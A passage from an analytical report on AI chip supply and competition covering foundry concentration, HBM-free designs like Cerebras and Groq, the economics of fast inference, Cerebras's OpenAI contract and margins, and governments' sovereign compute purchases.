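A startup that can't get enough wafers from TSMC can't quickly move its design to Samsung. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical design and make new test chips.

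### Designs that do without HBM

Five of the eight startups have avoided HBM, but seven have used TSMC:

| Company | Foundry | Uses HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | TSMC | No |
| d-Matrix | TSMC | No |
| Graphcore | TSMC | No |
| Tenstorrent | TSMC; in 2023 it chose Samsung for a later chip | No |
| Groq | Samsung | No |
| Etched | TSMC | Yes, in its original design |
| MatX | TSMC | Yes |
| SambaNova | TSMC | Yes |

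Cerebras has gone furthest in avoiding scarce parts, using no HBM, CoWoS packaging or 3nm wafers. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, argues that HBM costs have pushed up Nvidia's prices and that this helps Cerebras compete, according to CNA's *Cerebras raises annual targets on strong AI chip demand* (2026).

Avoiding HBM takes much more wafer area per gigabyte of memory. Cerebras's chip holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM on 46,225 square millimeters of silicon, or about 1,050 square millimeters per gigabyte. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and two main processor chips of at most about 860 square millimeters each, the largest area a standard lithography machine can print at once. That comes to about 6 square millimeters of processor silicon per gigabyte, not counting the memory chips, which come from other factories.

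Cerebras would need 32 chips, each taking up a whole wafer, to hold the weights of Kimi K3, the 1,400-gigabyte model from the AgentX tests. Five Rubin GPUs could also hold them, and the main processor chips of those GPUs together cover about an eighth of a wafer. This compares only storage, and Cerebras's wafers also provide far more arithmetic and much faster memory. But storage matters more as models grow, and an SRAM design then needs more wafers from the same foundry that everyone else uses.

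Older wafers aren't plentiful either. Cerebras's newest system, from August 2026, still uses TSMC's 5nm process, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*. TSMC's 5nm lines were full in the second quarter, and TSMC is converting some of them to 3nm. Cerebras's cloud now also uses AMD GPUs to process prompts, according to CNA, and those GPUs need HBM and advanced packaging. Avoiding scarce parts has given Cerebras more room to grow, but its supply chain still isn't independent.

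### Other foundries and other places

Samsung is the most credible alternative for a startup today because it already makes an accelerator in volume, Nvidia's Groq 3. It also has large memory profits to invest. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung through 2033, more than the foundry business's total revenue in 2025. Yet Samsung's share of the foundry market has fallen from 12.4 percent in early 2023 to 5.9 percent, according to UDN. New orders have not yet reversed that decline.

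Intel's clearest progress is in packaging. Wei acknowledges that Intel has strong support from the US government, which took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025. Apple and others are reportedly possible customers for Intel's wafers, but according to the brokerage report from June, Apple was unlikely to move even its older products to Intel.

TSMC's plants in Arizona spread production beyond Taiwan without adding a competitor. The company plans to invest $265 billion there and expects its second Arizona plant to start production in the third quarter of 2027. For now, TecnoAndroid reports, it flies wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, so an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would still delay accelerators with American-made processors. TSMC also plans to build packaging plants in Arizona.

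Two newcomers would become real competitors if they succeeded. One is Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 and heavily funded by the government. It made its first working 2nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. That schedule would be about as fast as Wei thinks possible, and its first plant would still be small compared with TSMC's.

The other newcomer is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX want to build in Texas. SpaceX has planned it with Intel, but Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was also in talks. He insists that TSMC would run any joint plant itself. On those terms, Terafab would add capacity, but TSMC would still control production.

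Chinese foundries are growing, but more slowly than TSMC. The three largest had 8.5 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), although SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent in that quarter. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, which makes advanced chips harder and more expensive to produce there. SMIC gives Huawei a supply of chips that doesn't depend on TSMC, but it is not a realistic option for most American startups.

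### Whether high profits will bring in new suppliers

The economic case for new suppliers is strong. SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Profits like these attract investment, and past memory shortages have often ended in a glut.

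Memory shows signs of this. The Chinese company CXMT nearly doubled its share of the market for DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, to 7 percent in a year. It plans a second plant in Beijing, and analysts at Counterpoint Research expect its stock market listing to help pay for HBM capacity, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). A fourth large HBM maker seems quite possible by about 2030, though export controls and customers' caution may keep it mainly in China at first.

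Foundries are harder to challenge, and most of the new capacity belongs to the leader, TSMC. It accounted for 78.7 percent of the increase in the ten largest foundries' revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment this year, about five times the 2025 revenue of Samsung's foundry business. Investment on this scale could end the shortage of wafers while increasing TSMC's market share. Sutton's argument about growing markets predicts a similar outcome from spending on research.

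A new foundry also has to bet on demand several years away. One that began work now might reach volume production in about 2031, when TSMC's 20 new plants will presumably be running. If AI spending had slumped by then, the newcomer would probably suffer first, because it would have high costs and few loyal customers.

Chip design can change faster than manufacturing. Google's share of compute sold rose sharply in less than two years, while TSMC's share of the foundry market only grew over a similar period. Manufacturing will therefore probably stay more concentrated than design into the early 2030s, mainly because of leading-edge wafers and EUV machines. Memory and packaging could become less concentrated sooner. This forecast would look wrong if Samsung or Intel were making the main processors for Google, Amazon or Nvidia in large volume by 2029.

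## Fast inference as an opening for rivals

Startups have had their greatest success so far with fast inference. Cerebras and Groq built chips that generate an answer for one user much faster than a GPU can. Cerebras won a contract worth more than $20 billion from OpenAI, and Nvidia now sells racks based on Groq's design. These chips are fast because they keep the model in SRAM, which also makes them an expensive way to run a large model.

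### Why memory limits decode

During decode, a chip has to read the weights again for every token. If it serves one user at a time and gets one token from each reading, its speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in the AgentX tests, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion per token, according to Quilici and colleagues. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model that has many separate blocks of weights in each layer and sends each token through only a few. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a chip must read 24.5 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's GB300 reads its memory at about 8,000 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 330 tokens per second (8,000 ÷ 24.5).

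The same division for other chips uses the bandwidth that Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, give for the WSE-3, Cerebras's wafer-sized chip:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | HBM | 8 | 330 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | HBM | 22 | 900 |
| Groq 3 | SRAM | 150 | 6,100 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 21,000 | 860,000 |

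No service comes close to 860,000 tokens per second. The WSE-3's arithmetic units would limit it to about 160,000, and real services on Cerebras machines run at roughly 750 to 2,000. Each token has to pass through the model's layers in order, moving from one part of the wafer to the next and often to another wafer, and each step takes time. Once SRAM removes the memory limit, these smaller delays set the speed.

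GPU operators can also raise the ceiling above 330. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens each time the GPU reads the weights. If it produces three each time, the ceiling triples. Operators can also divide the weights among eight GPUs that read at the same time, which raises the ceiling to about 2,600, but the GPUs then have to exchange results in every layer, which uses up much of the gain.

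### Storing a large model in SRAM

A chip reads only 24.5 gigabytes for each token of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the next token may need different blocks of weights, so the system has to hold all 1.6 trillion. At half a byte each, they take up 800 gigabytes. Xie and colleagues treat one Cerebras system, 16 Nvidia GPUs and about 50 Groq chips as comparable amounts of hardware, worth around $1 million. At those rates, just storing the weights costs:

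| Chip | Memory per chip (gigabytes) | Chips needed | Approximate cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 32 |

A working service also needs memory for the KV cache, which holds each user's history. Xie and colleagues allot 24 Cerebras systems to DeepSeek V4 and calculate that the same money would buy five GB300 racks. After storing the weights, the 24 wafers have about 256 gigabytes left, while the five racks have about 96,000, even if each rack keeps its own copy of the model. The GPU buyer has some 375 times as much fast memory for users' histories. Each Cerebras system comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for this purpose, but data can enter or leave the wafer at only 150 gigabytes per second.

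Silicon accounts for little of the cost of a Cerebras system. Xie and colleagues put the price of a wafer at about $20,000 and the parts for a whole system at $450,000. Much of the rest pays for unusual equipment, such as modules that feed 25 kilowatts into a single piece of silicon and a cold plate that can slide as the wafer expands.

### Batching and the point where costs cross

A GPU operator lowers the cost per token by batching, which means serving many users with each reading of the weights. Every user's history still has to be read separately, so a larger batch slows everyone down. The trade-off has a simple form when memory is the only limit. Suppose every user gets v tokens per second. The GPU reads the weights v times a second and spends the rest of its bandwidth on the histories:

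total tokens per second = (bandwidth − weights × v) ÷ history per user

A hypothetical model has 24.5 gigabytes of weights, uses all of them for every token and keeps 1 gigabyte of history per user. A GPU with 8,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth can give about 135 users 50 tokens per second each, or about 6,775 tokens per second in total. At 300 tokens per second each, it can serve only about two users, and the total falls to about 650.

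The same model fits on one Cerebras wafer and leaves room for 19 users. If each gets 2,000 tokens per second, the wafer produces 38,000. It costs about as much as 16 GPUs, which compare as follows:

| Speed each GPU user gets | Total from 16 GPUs | Total from one wafer | Cheaper per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 108,400 | 38,000 | GPUs, by 2.9 times |
| 150 | 69,200 | 38,000 | GPUs, by 1.8 times |
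| 230 | 37,840 | 38,000 | About equal |
| 300 | 10,400 | 38,000 | Wafer, by 3.7 times |

Wafer-scale chips are cheaper than GPUs only at speeds above about 230 tokens per second. Customers who are satisfied with 50 tokens per second are therefore better off with GPUs, while those who want 300 or more are better off with wafer-scale chips.

Cerebras suits small models much better than one the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a model that large, the crossing moves to a higher speed, because the buyer needs 19 wafers before serving anyone. Each wafer holds a group of layers and passes its results to the next, so a single user's token keeps one wafer busy while the other 18 wait. To keep all 19 busy, the operator needs at least 19 tokens from different users in progress, and each of those users needs space for a history.

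### Measured speeds

Outside measurements confirm that Cerebras is fast. Cerebras (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured close to 1,000 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, the first trillion-weight model Cerebras has served. The firm measured 54 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at normal speed. The models differ, so the hardware doesn't explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a closer comparison. It reports that in the Ultrafast service, previewed in August 2026, Cerebras machines ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Both figures are the seller's best cases. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model at the time, and three months earlier Xie and colleagues had doubted that Cerebras could serve very large models economically. They had expected fewer than 1,000 tokens per second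 for any model with more than a trillion weights and a long memory, which fits what OpenAI announced.

Cerebras has reached higher speeds with smaller models. Codex-Spark, a coding model OpenAI released in February, runs on its chips at up to 2,000 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues describe it as a 120-billion-weight model trained on the output of a much larger one.

Cost is much harder to check because AgentX, the best public test of it, has so far covered only GPUs. Xie and colleagues also found that Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of text per request, while nearly half of their own firm's agent requests were longer. A speed test with short prompts can therefore make Cerebras look more useful for agents than it is.

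### What customers pay for speed

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, charges very different prices for the same model at different speeds. These are the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Service | Price relative to Standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Background, finished within 8 hours | 0.6 | $24 |
| Background, finished within 2 hours | 0.7 | $28 |
| Standard | 1 | $40 |
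| Fast | 2 | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | 3 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 6 | $240 |

From March, the most impatient customers will pay ten times as much per token as the most patient. Anthropic also charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran at 2.5 times the speed, an advantage that later slipped to about 1.75 times. Even so, SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Xie and colleagues' article, spent 80 percent of its AI budget on the fast version in April. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast version, many of the firm's engineers stayed with the older model. They are hardly typical customers, but they gave up some quality for speed at their own firm's expense.

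It is less clear how much of this money reaches the makers of SRAM chips. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the normal speed, which GPUs can deliver with smaller batches. The August preview ran on Cerebras, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers Ultrafast to every user of GPT-6 Astra without naming the hardware. Cerebras said in November that it lacked the capacity for a broad launch, so either few customers use the tier or OpenAI runs some of it on other chips. If OpenAI does use other chips, the high price would be good evidence of demand for speed but weaker evidence of demand for Cerebras.

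Whether the premium is worth paying depends heavily on the task. Suppose a developer asks for 30,000 tokens of code and does nothing until they arrive. This takes a little over nine minutes at 54 tokens per second and 40 seconds at 750. At the March price, the faster answer costs $7.20 instead of $1.20, so the employer pays about $42 per hour of waiting avoided, which many companies would accept.

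The median AgentX request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If 96 percent of the input is already in the cache, the request costs about 12 cents at Standard rates and 71 cents at six times those rates. The faster chip saves less than eight seconds of decode, so the buyer pays around $280 per hour saved. Most of that premium is for input tokens, and faster decode doesn't speed up input processing. Ultrafast may also shorten prefill, which would lower the price per hour saved. At these prices, fast tokens suit long answers that someone is waiting for better than the short steps that make up most agent traffic.

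### Cerebras and its contract with OpenAI

Cerebras is the best test of whether a startup can sustain a business by selling fast inference. Its agreement with OpenAI, signed in December 2025, covers 750 megawatts of computing, which Cerebras is to deliver in stages through 2028. OpenAI will use each stage for three or four years and can extend that to five. It also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts. OpenAI's payments cover data center rent, power and security, which Cerebras counts as revenue, so part of the deal's $20 billion will go to landlords and utilities.

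OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest, and it waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing. In addition, it received a warrant for 33.4 million Cerebras shares at almost no cost. About 70 percent of those shares depend on Cerebras delivering capacity, including capacity that OpenAI has not yet ordered. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could end up with 12 percent of the company. At the $82 a share that Cerebras used in its accounts, the full warrant is worth $2.7 billion, or roughly a tenth of what OpenAI is expected to pay. The warrant works much like a discount, as AMD's share offer to OpenAI does.

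*Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that by the end of September Cerebras had supplied less capacity than its contract with OpenAI required. OpenAI has been earning credits since October 1, and each day of delay shortens the term of the delayed stage. Cerebras's finance chief, Bob Komin, says the credits are small relative to the contract. Zacks reports that the company expects to be back on schedule in the second half of 2027.

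According to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as forecast raise, surprise profit ease AI spending worries* (2026), Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman blames industry-wide shortages of land and power, not chip production. That is plausible, since larger companies report the same problem. But Cerebras's machines also appear harder to house than Nvidia's. They need cooling water at about 21 degrees Celsius, while Nvidia's GB200 rack, the predecessor to the GB300, belongs to a family of systems that can take water at 45. They also need nearly three times as much coolant per kilowatt. A building designed for Nvidia's racks may therefore need larger pumps and extra chillers. Xie and colleagues expect the next system, the CS-4, to bring coolant flow per kilowatt close to Nvidia's level.

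Money could also become a constraint. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* (2026) reports that Cerebras used to sell machines to customers who then paid to house and run them. Now it has to build much of the capacity itself and collect the revenue over several years. If each system and its cooling draw 30 kilowatts, 750 megawatts would power 25,000 systems, whose parts would cost about $11 billion in total by Xie and colleagues' estimate. Cerebras had $7.8 billion in cash and investments at the end of September. It will receive payments as it builds, but Feldman has said the company is looking at ways to raise more money.

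### Other customers and margins

Two customers provided about 72 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter, according to onvista's *Cerebras* (2026). New agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft should reduce that share. Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026) reports that Cerebras's service will become available on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, in the first quarter of 2027. Feldman expects the first revenue from Microsoft in the same quarter. Cerebras signed the Oracle deal after September, so its $26.1 billion backlog doesn't include it.

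The Oracle and Microsoft deals may help Cerebras with space as well as revenue, because both companies will put its machines in their own data centers. But the deals also make Cerebras dependent on hyperscalers, and Amazon and Microsoft both design competing chips that they could later favor. Ownership of compute stays as concentrated as before, because the hyperscalers control access to the machines even when a startup designs the chips.

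Cerebras's margins suggest that customers value its speed, but not enough yet to give it profits like Nvidia's. Its adjusted gross margin was 41 percent in the third quarter. Techzine's *Cerebras stock drops 10 percent as margins fall short of rivals* (2026) puts Nvidia's in the mid-70s and AMD's in the mid-50s. Cerebras's adjusted figure leaves out some real costs, including the warrants it gives to large customers. Under standard accounting rules, its margin was 20 percent, down from 40 percent a year earlier.

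Some of the weakness in Cerebras's margins should be temporary. The company has been renting back its own systems from a customer because it had too few for its cloud, and filling an old hardware order at a low price. Newer cloud contracts pay better, and the adjusted cloud margin rose from 41.8 to 46.9 percent in one quarter. Cerebras forecasts a total margin of 47 to 49 percent for the fourth quarter and aims for 60 percent in the long run. If it reaches that target while delivering on time, the case that fast inference can support an independent chip company will be much stronger.

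### Splitting prefill from decode

A chip that is excellent at decode may be a poor buy for prefill, where arithmetic matters far more than memory speed. A million dollars' worth of Blackwell GPUs has about 14 times the peak arithmetic throughput of a Cerebras system, although the GPU figure is for less precise 4-bit numbers.

Several companies now divide the work. A GPU or similar chip reads the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over a network to a second chip, which generates the answer. The designs differ mainly in which chips they pair:

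| Companies | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras and Amazon | Amazon's Trainium 3 | Cerebras wafer |
| Cerebras and AMD | AMD GPU | Cerebras wafer |
| SambaNova and Intel | GPU | SambaNova's reconfigurable chip |
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU | Rubin GPU and Groq 3 together |

Cerebras announced its partnership with AMD in July and expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt. This is the seller's forecast, but the reasoning is sound, because wafers no longer needed for prefill can be used for decode. Even a doubling would be valuable to a company short of data center power.

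In the SambaNova design, Intel's general-purpose Xeon processors run the tools that an agent calls, such as a web search or a program test, according to Huxiu's *GPU帝国松动* (2026). This gives Intel a place in the system even though its AI accelerators have sold poorly.

A 3-gigabyte cache takes at least 20 milliseconds to enter a single wafer at 150 gigabytes per second, long enough to generate 15 tokens at Ultrafast speed. Cerebras can't easily add more connections because a lithography machine prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer. Any circuits for outside links would have to appear in every copy, including those in the middle, where they would be useless. The company is working on a second wafer that would carry data in and out as light.

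The split makes a startup's chip easier to sell, because a customer can keep its GPUs and add the chip for decode without trusting the startup with all its work. But the startup then needs a partner's GPUs to be available, and Nvidia has the most GPUs to offer.

### Nvidia's racks with Groq chips

Nvidia's LPX rack holds 256 Groq 3 chips and works beside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia can move prefill to the GPUs and also split decode between the two kinds of chip. Within each layer, the GPUs handle attention, the step that uses the user's history, because their HBM has room to store it, and the Groq chips handle the large blocks of weights that follow. The two kinds of chip have to exchange data in every layer for every token, so they need very fast links. Each Groq 3 has about eight times the external bandwidth of a Cerebras wafer.

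This design avoids the worst problem of SRAM because the histories no longer take up space that the weights need. The weights are still just as large, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would need six or seven LPX racks, or fewer if the GPUs held some of the weights. Nvidia's product is therefore not a cheap alternative to Cerebras. At Xie and colleagues' rates, the Groq chips would cost more than wafers with the same capacity.

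Nvidia can still sell fast inference hardware more easily than its rivals can. A cloud company that already runs Rubin racks can buy the faster option from the same supplier, with the same software and support. Nvidia can also discount the package or finance it, as it does elsewhere.

### Whether the opening will stay open

Ordinary GPUs may be a greater threat to the SRAM startups than Nvidia's Groq racks. Rubin has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300. If a Rubin GPU costs twice as much as the older GPU in the hypothetical case above, so that one wafer costs as much as eight Rubin GPUs, the crossing point rises from 230 tokens per second to about 700. A customer who wanted 300 tokens per second would have had good reason to choose the wafer a year ago but would now be better off with GPUs.

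The amount of SRAM on Cerebras's chips has almost stopped growing. The first chip had 18 gigabytes, the second 40 and the third 44. TSMC's newer manufacturing processes shrink SRAM cells very little, so the CS-4 will also have 44 gigabytes, although it runs faster. Cerebras and Nvidia are both looking at stacking more memory on top of their SRAM chips. Xie and colleagues think this will be harder for Cerebras, which would have to bond two entire wafers without cracking or misaligning them. Cerebras plans to follow the CS-4 with the CS-5 in the summer of 2027.

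Better models could help Cerebras more than new hardware could. Xie and colleagues guessed in May that a model with 120 billion weights would match GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best, within a year. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would take up 60 gigabytes and fit on two wafers instead of 19. New methods of compressing the KV cache also help a chip with little memory. But the largest models keep growing, and customers may not accept last year's quality for long just to get faster responses.

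Nvidia's entry hasn't driven customers away from Cerebras so far. Oracle and Microsoft signed their deals after Nvidia had announced full production of its Groq racks. The GPU shortage may be part of the reason, since Feldman says long waits and high prices for GPUs are pushing hardware customers toward alternatives. Such orders could disappear when supply improves, so they are weaker evidence of demand for speed than OpenAI's contract is.

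Other startups are still entering. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has discussed an early purchase from Fractile, which wants to place memory and arithmetic units close together on one chip. Fractile says it could run leading models 25 times faster at a tenth of the cost, but it has no commercial product and may not have one until about 2027. d-Matrix says its rack gives each user 500 tokens per second on a model with 70 billion weights. GPUs running small batches are serious competition for models of that size.

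### How large the demand could become

A small share of fast tokens can bring in a large share of revenue. If customers buy 5 percent of their tokens at six times the normal price, those tokens account for 24 percent of their spending. If they buy 10 percent at that price, the share rises to 40 percent.

Agents could raise demand for fast inference because they work through long chains of steps, each of which depends on the one before. A task that needs 500 answers in a row finishes much sooner if each answer takes one second instead of ten. The gain is smaller when other work takes up much of the time. If decode accounts for 60 percent of a task's time and becomes 14 times faster, the whole task becomes only about 2.3 times faster, because the agent still has to wait for prefill, searches and program tests. Faster search and testing tools would therefore make fast decode more valuable.

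Agents also weaken the demand for speed in one respect, because someone who runs 20 agents overnight isn't waiting for any of them. OpenAI gives such customers a 40 percent discount for waiting up to eight hours for an answer. Speed is worth most when a person is waiting or a delay costs money, as in OpenAI's own examples, which include finding the cause of an outage and analyzing markets while prices are moving.

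OpenAI's orders give a rough idea of how much compute a startup might supply. The 750 megawatts it is buying from Cerebras are about 3 percent of the capacity it has ordered, which also includes 26 gigawatts of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom systems. If OpenAI takes up its whole option with Cerebras, that share would rise to about 7 percent, which would be an enormous business for Cerebras but a modest change in the market. If one startup supplied 7 percent of all compute, taking share from the other designers in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip design would fall from about 4,800 to 4,200, still far above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

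OpenAI's decision on whether to take its option on the remaining 1.25 gigawatts will show most clearly how much speed is worth. By the time it has to choose, it should have its own Jalapeno chip in volume and plenty of Rubin GPUs to compare with Cerebras's wafers. If it takes the option, that would mean a specialist can compete with Nvidia's newest products. If it lets the option lapse but keeps selling Ultrafast, that would mean customers still want speed but the startups have lost their advantage in supplying it.

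## Governments as buyers of alternatives

Outside China, governments have mostly bought Nvidia's chips, even though many want to depend less on foreign technology and some can pay more for a second supplier than a company would. They have done so largely because Nvidia can give them most of what they mean by sovereign compute.

### What sovereign compute means

CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* points out that "sovereign AI" has no settled definition, and some governments use it to mean control of everything from chips to software. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, looks at how much compute a country has on its territory, who owns the data centers and who supplies the accelerators. Where the chips are made also matters, because a country with its own chip designer may still depend on a factory in Taiwan.

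| What the government wants | What it guards against | Can Nvidia provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on national soil | Foreign control over the site | Yes |
| National ownership | A foreign cloud company cutting off service or handing over data | Yes, by selling to a local company |
| Chips designed at home | A foreign designer or its government refusing to sell | Only for the United States |
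| Chips made at home | A war, blockade or disaster at a foreign factory | Not yet, even for the United States, because wafers made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging |

Machines are subject to the law of the country they are in, which gives that country some power to regulate how people use them, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins discuss in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Ownership also matters, because some laws apply to a cloud provider wherever it stores data. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* notes that the US CLOUD Act can compel an American company to disclose data it stores in Europe.

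According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centers on their own soil run by domestic cloud companies. Most of the chips in the data centers they studied were Nvidia's.

Nvidia has encouraged governments to think of sovereignty as ownership. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* traces the idea's spread to speeches by Jensen Huang in Paris and Dubai in 2023 and 2024, and calls Nvidia a main driver and beneficiary of it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, argued on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that a country will give land and power to a local cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler.

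If she is right, sovereignty rules can help Nvidia against its strongest competitors. Customers still get most TPUs and Trainium chips by renting them from Google and Amazon. A government that insists on a local owner therefore rules out most of these chips, while Nvidia can sell to whichever local company the government picks. Google has begun to sell TPUs outright, which may weaken this advantage.

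Local ownership gives much less protection against export controls. A country can keep running the Nvidia machines it already has, but it may need American permission to buy more.

### National orders for Nvidia systems

The largest national order is also one of the least certain. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has announced up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, but its latest plan covers about 27,000, less than 5 percent of them. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), about 6,000 are due in the last quarter of 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an earlier first phase was for 18,000 and that deliveries depend on US export approval.

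Much of this compute will serve foreign customers. In HUMAIN's latest plan, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The cloud company Nebius has also signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at another Saudi site. HUMAIN needs such tenants to attract outside financing, so Saudi Arabia is building compute partly for export.

South Korea's program has made more progress. Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, reports that 60,000 of the program's 260,000 GPUs are allocated to the internet company Naver's cloud unit and 50,000 each to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the government. Companies are to receive about four-fifths of the national order. The government has secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s and expects the rest of its share by early 2027. At least 10,000 GPUs are already in use, according to CNA's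 *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026).

Europe's public machines are smaller but mostly real. Air Street Press counts 23,536 Nvidia chips in JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. Two private systems often described as sovereign are also running:

| Program | Nvidia GPUs planned | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 | Some systems running; about 27,000 GPUs in the October plan |
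| South Korea | 260,000 | Government has secured about 21,000 of its 50,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | Running |
| Mistral's Bruno, France | 13,800 | Running |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10,000 | Running |

Even the largest of these orders is small compared with what hyperscalers buy. In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. South Korea's whole program is 13 percent of that number.

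But sovereign sales are growing faster than the rest of Nvidia's business. They more than tripled over the year to October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, while Nvidia's data center revenue grew 2.1-fold, so their share of that revenue must have risen by more than 40 percent.

Nvidia also helps finance local buyers. It promises some regional cloud companies a minimum income from part of a data center, which makes banks more willing to lend. In return it receives a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. In November it paid about $1 billion for 4.13 percent of Naver, one of the largest buyers in the Korean program. Nvidia can therefore still receive part of the profits from locally owned compute.

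Some governments buy from several suppliers. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN runs AMD chips alongside Nvidia's and aims for up to a gigawatt of AMD capacity by 2030 (Combs, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026). The software company Adobe is moving some work to HUMAIN's Qualcomm accelerators (TelecomTV, *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, 2026). These purchases make chip design a little less concentrated. But AMD and Qualcomm are both large American companies, so buying from them doesn't protect Saudi Arabia from US export controls or help startups much.

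### Gulf money for Cerebras and Groq

Gulf governments and companies close to them were the largest early customers of two startups. Cerebras's first prospectus, from September 2024, showed that G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the government, provided 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. G42 was also an investor, and a US national security review of its stake delayed Cerebras's stock market listing.

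G42's orders gave Cerebras income and experience with large installations at a time when few others were buying. OpenAI's contract followed in December 2025, so in this case an anchor customer kept a startup going until commercial demand arrived. But OpenAI wanted speed and probably cared little about who had bought Cerebras machines before.

In February 2025 Groq announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia to expand its inference service there. That is more than Cerebras expects to sell in all of 2026. Ten months later Groq made its deal with Nvidia, which now sells the chip Saudi Arabia had backed as an alternative.

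### Support for domestic chip designers

A government can pay for a chip's development or place the first order, but a company needs customers who keep buying without a subsidy. The best evidence of success would be repeat orders from buyers who have no stake in the company. Few government-backed chip designers outside China can show many such orders.

South Korea has gone furthest in supporting alternatives to Nvidia. Rebellions, a startup that designs inference chips, raised $400 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $2.34 billion (양, *비투엔, 130억 출자 리벨리온 몸값 3.4조…사업 협력 확대*). The state-backed National Growth Fund was among the investors. Samsung, also an investor, has made Rebellions' chips, so South Korea is one of the few countries that can design and manufacture an accelerator at home.

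Rebellions' sales are still at an early stage. The company's chief executive, Sunghyun Park, said in July that it had begun to earn real revenue (界面, *三星电子支持的韩国AI芯片创企Rebellions计划明年在韩IPO*, 2026). In one project abroad, its chips help Mongolia's customs service classify goods. Rebellions can point to that project when selling to others, but the customer is another government.

Rebellions' largest opportunity now depends on Nvidia. *엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 묶어 SKT AI DC에...인프라 고도화 협력* (이, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement to combine Nvidia GPUs and Rebellions' next chip, the R200, in one rack. The GPUs would handle prefill and the R200 would handle decode. Deployment is expected from 2028 at SK Telecom, a Rebellions shareholder. The arrangement spares Rebellions much of the cost of building its own rack and supply chain, which an Nvidia manager put at more than $1 billion. But Nvidia will also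 sell GPUs for each rack that Rebellions sells this way.

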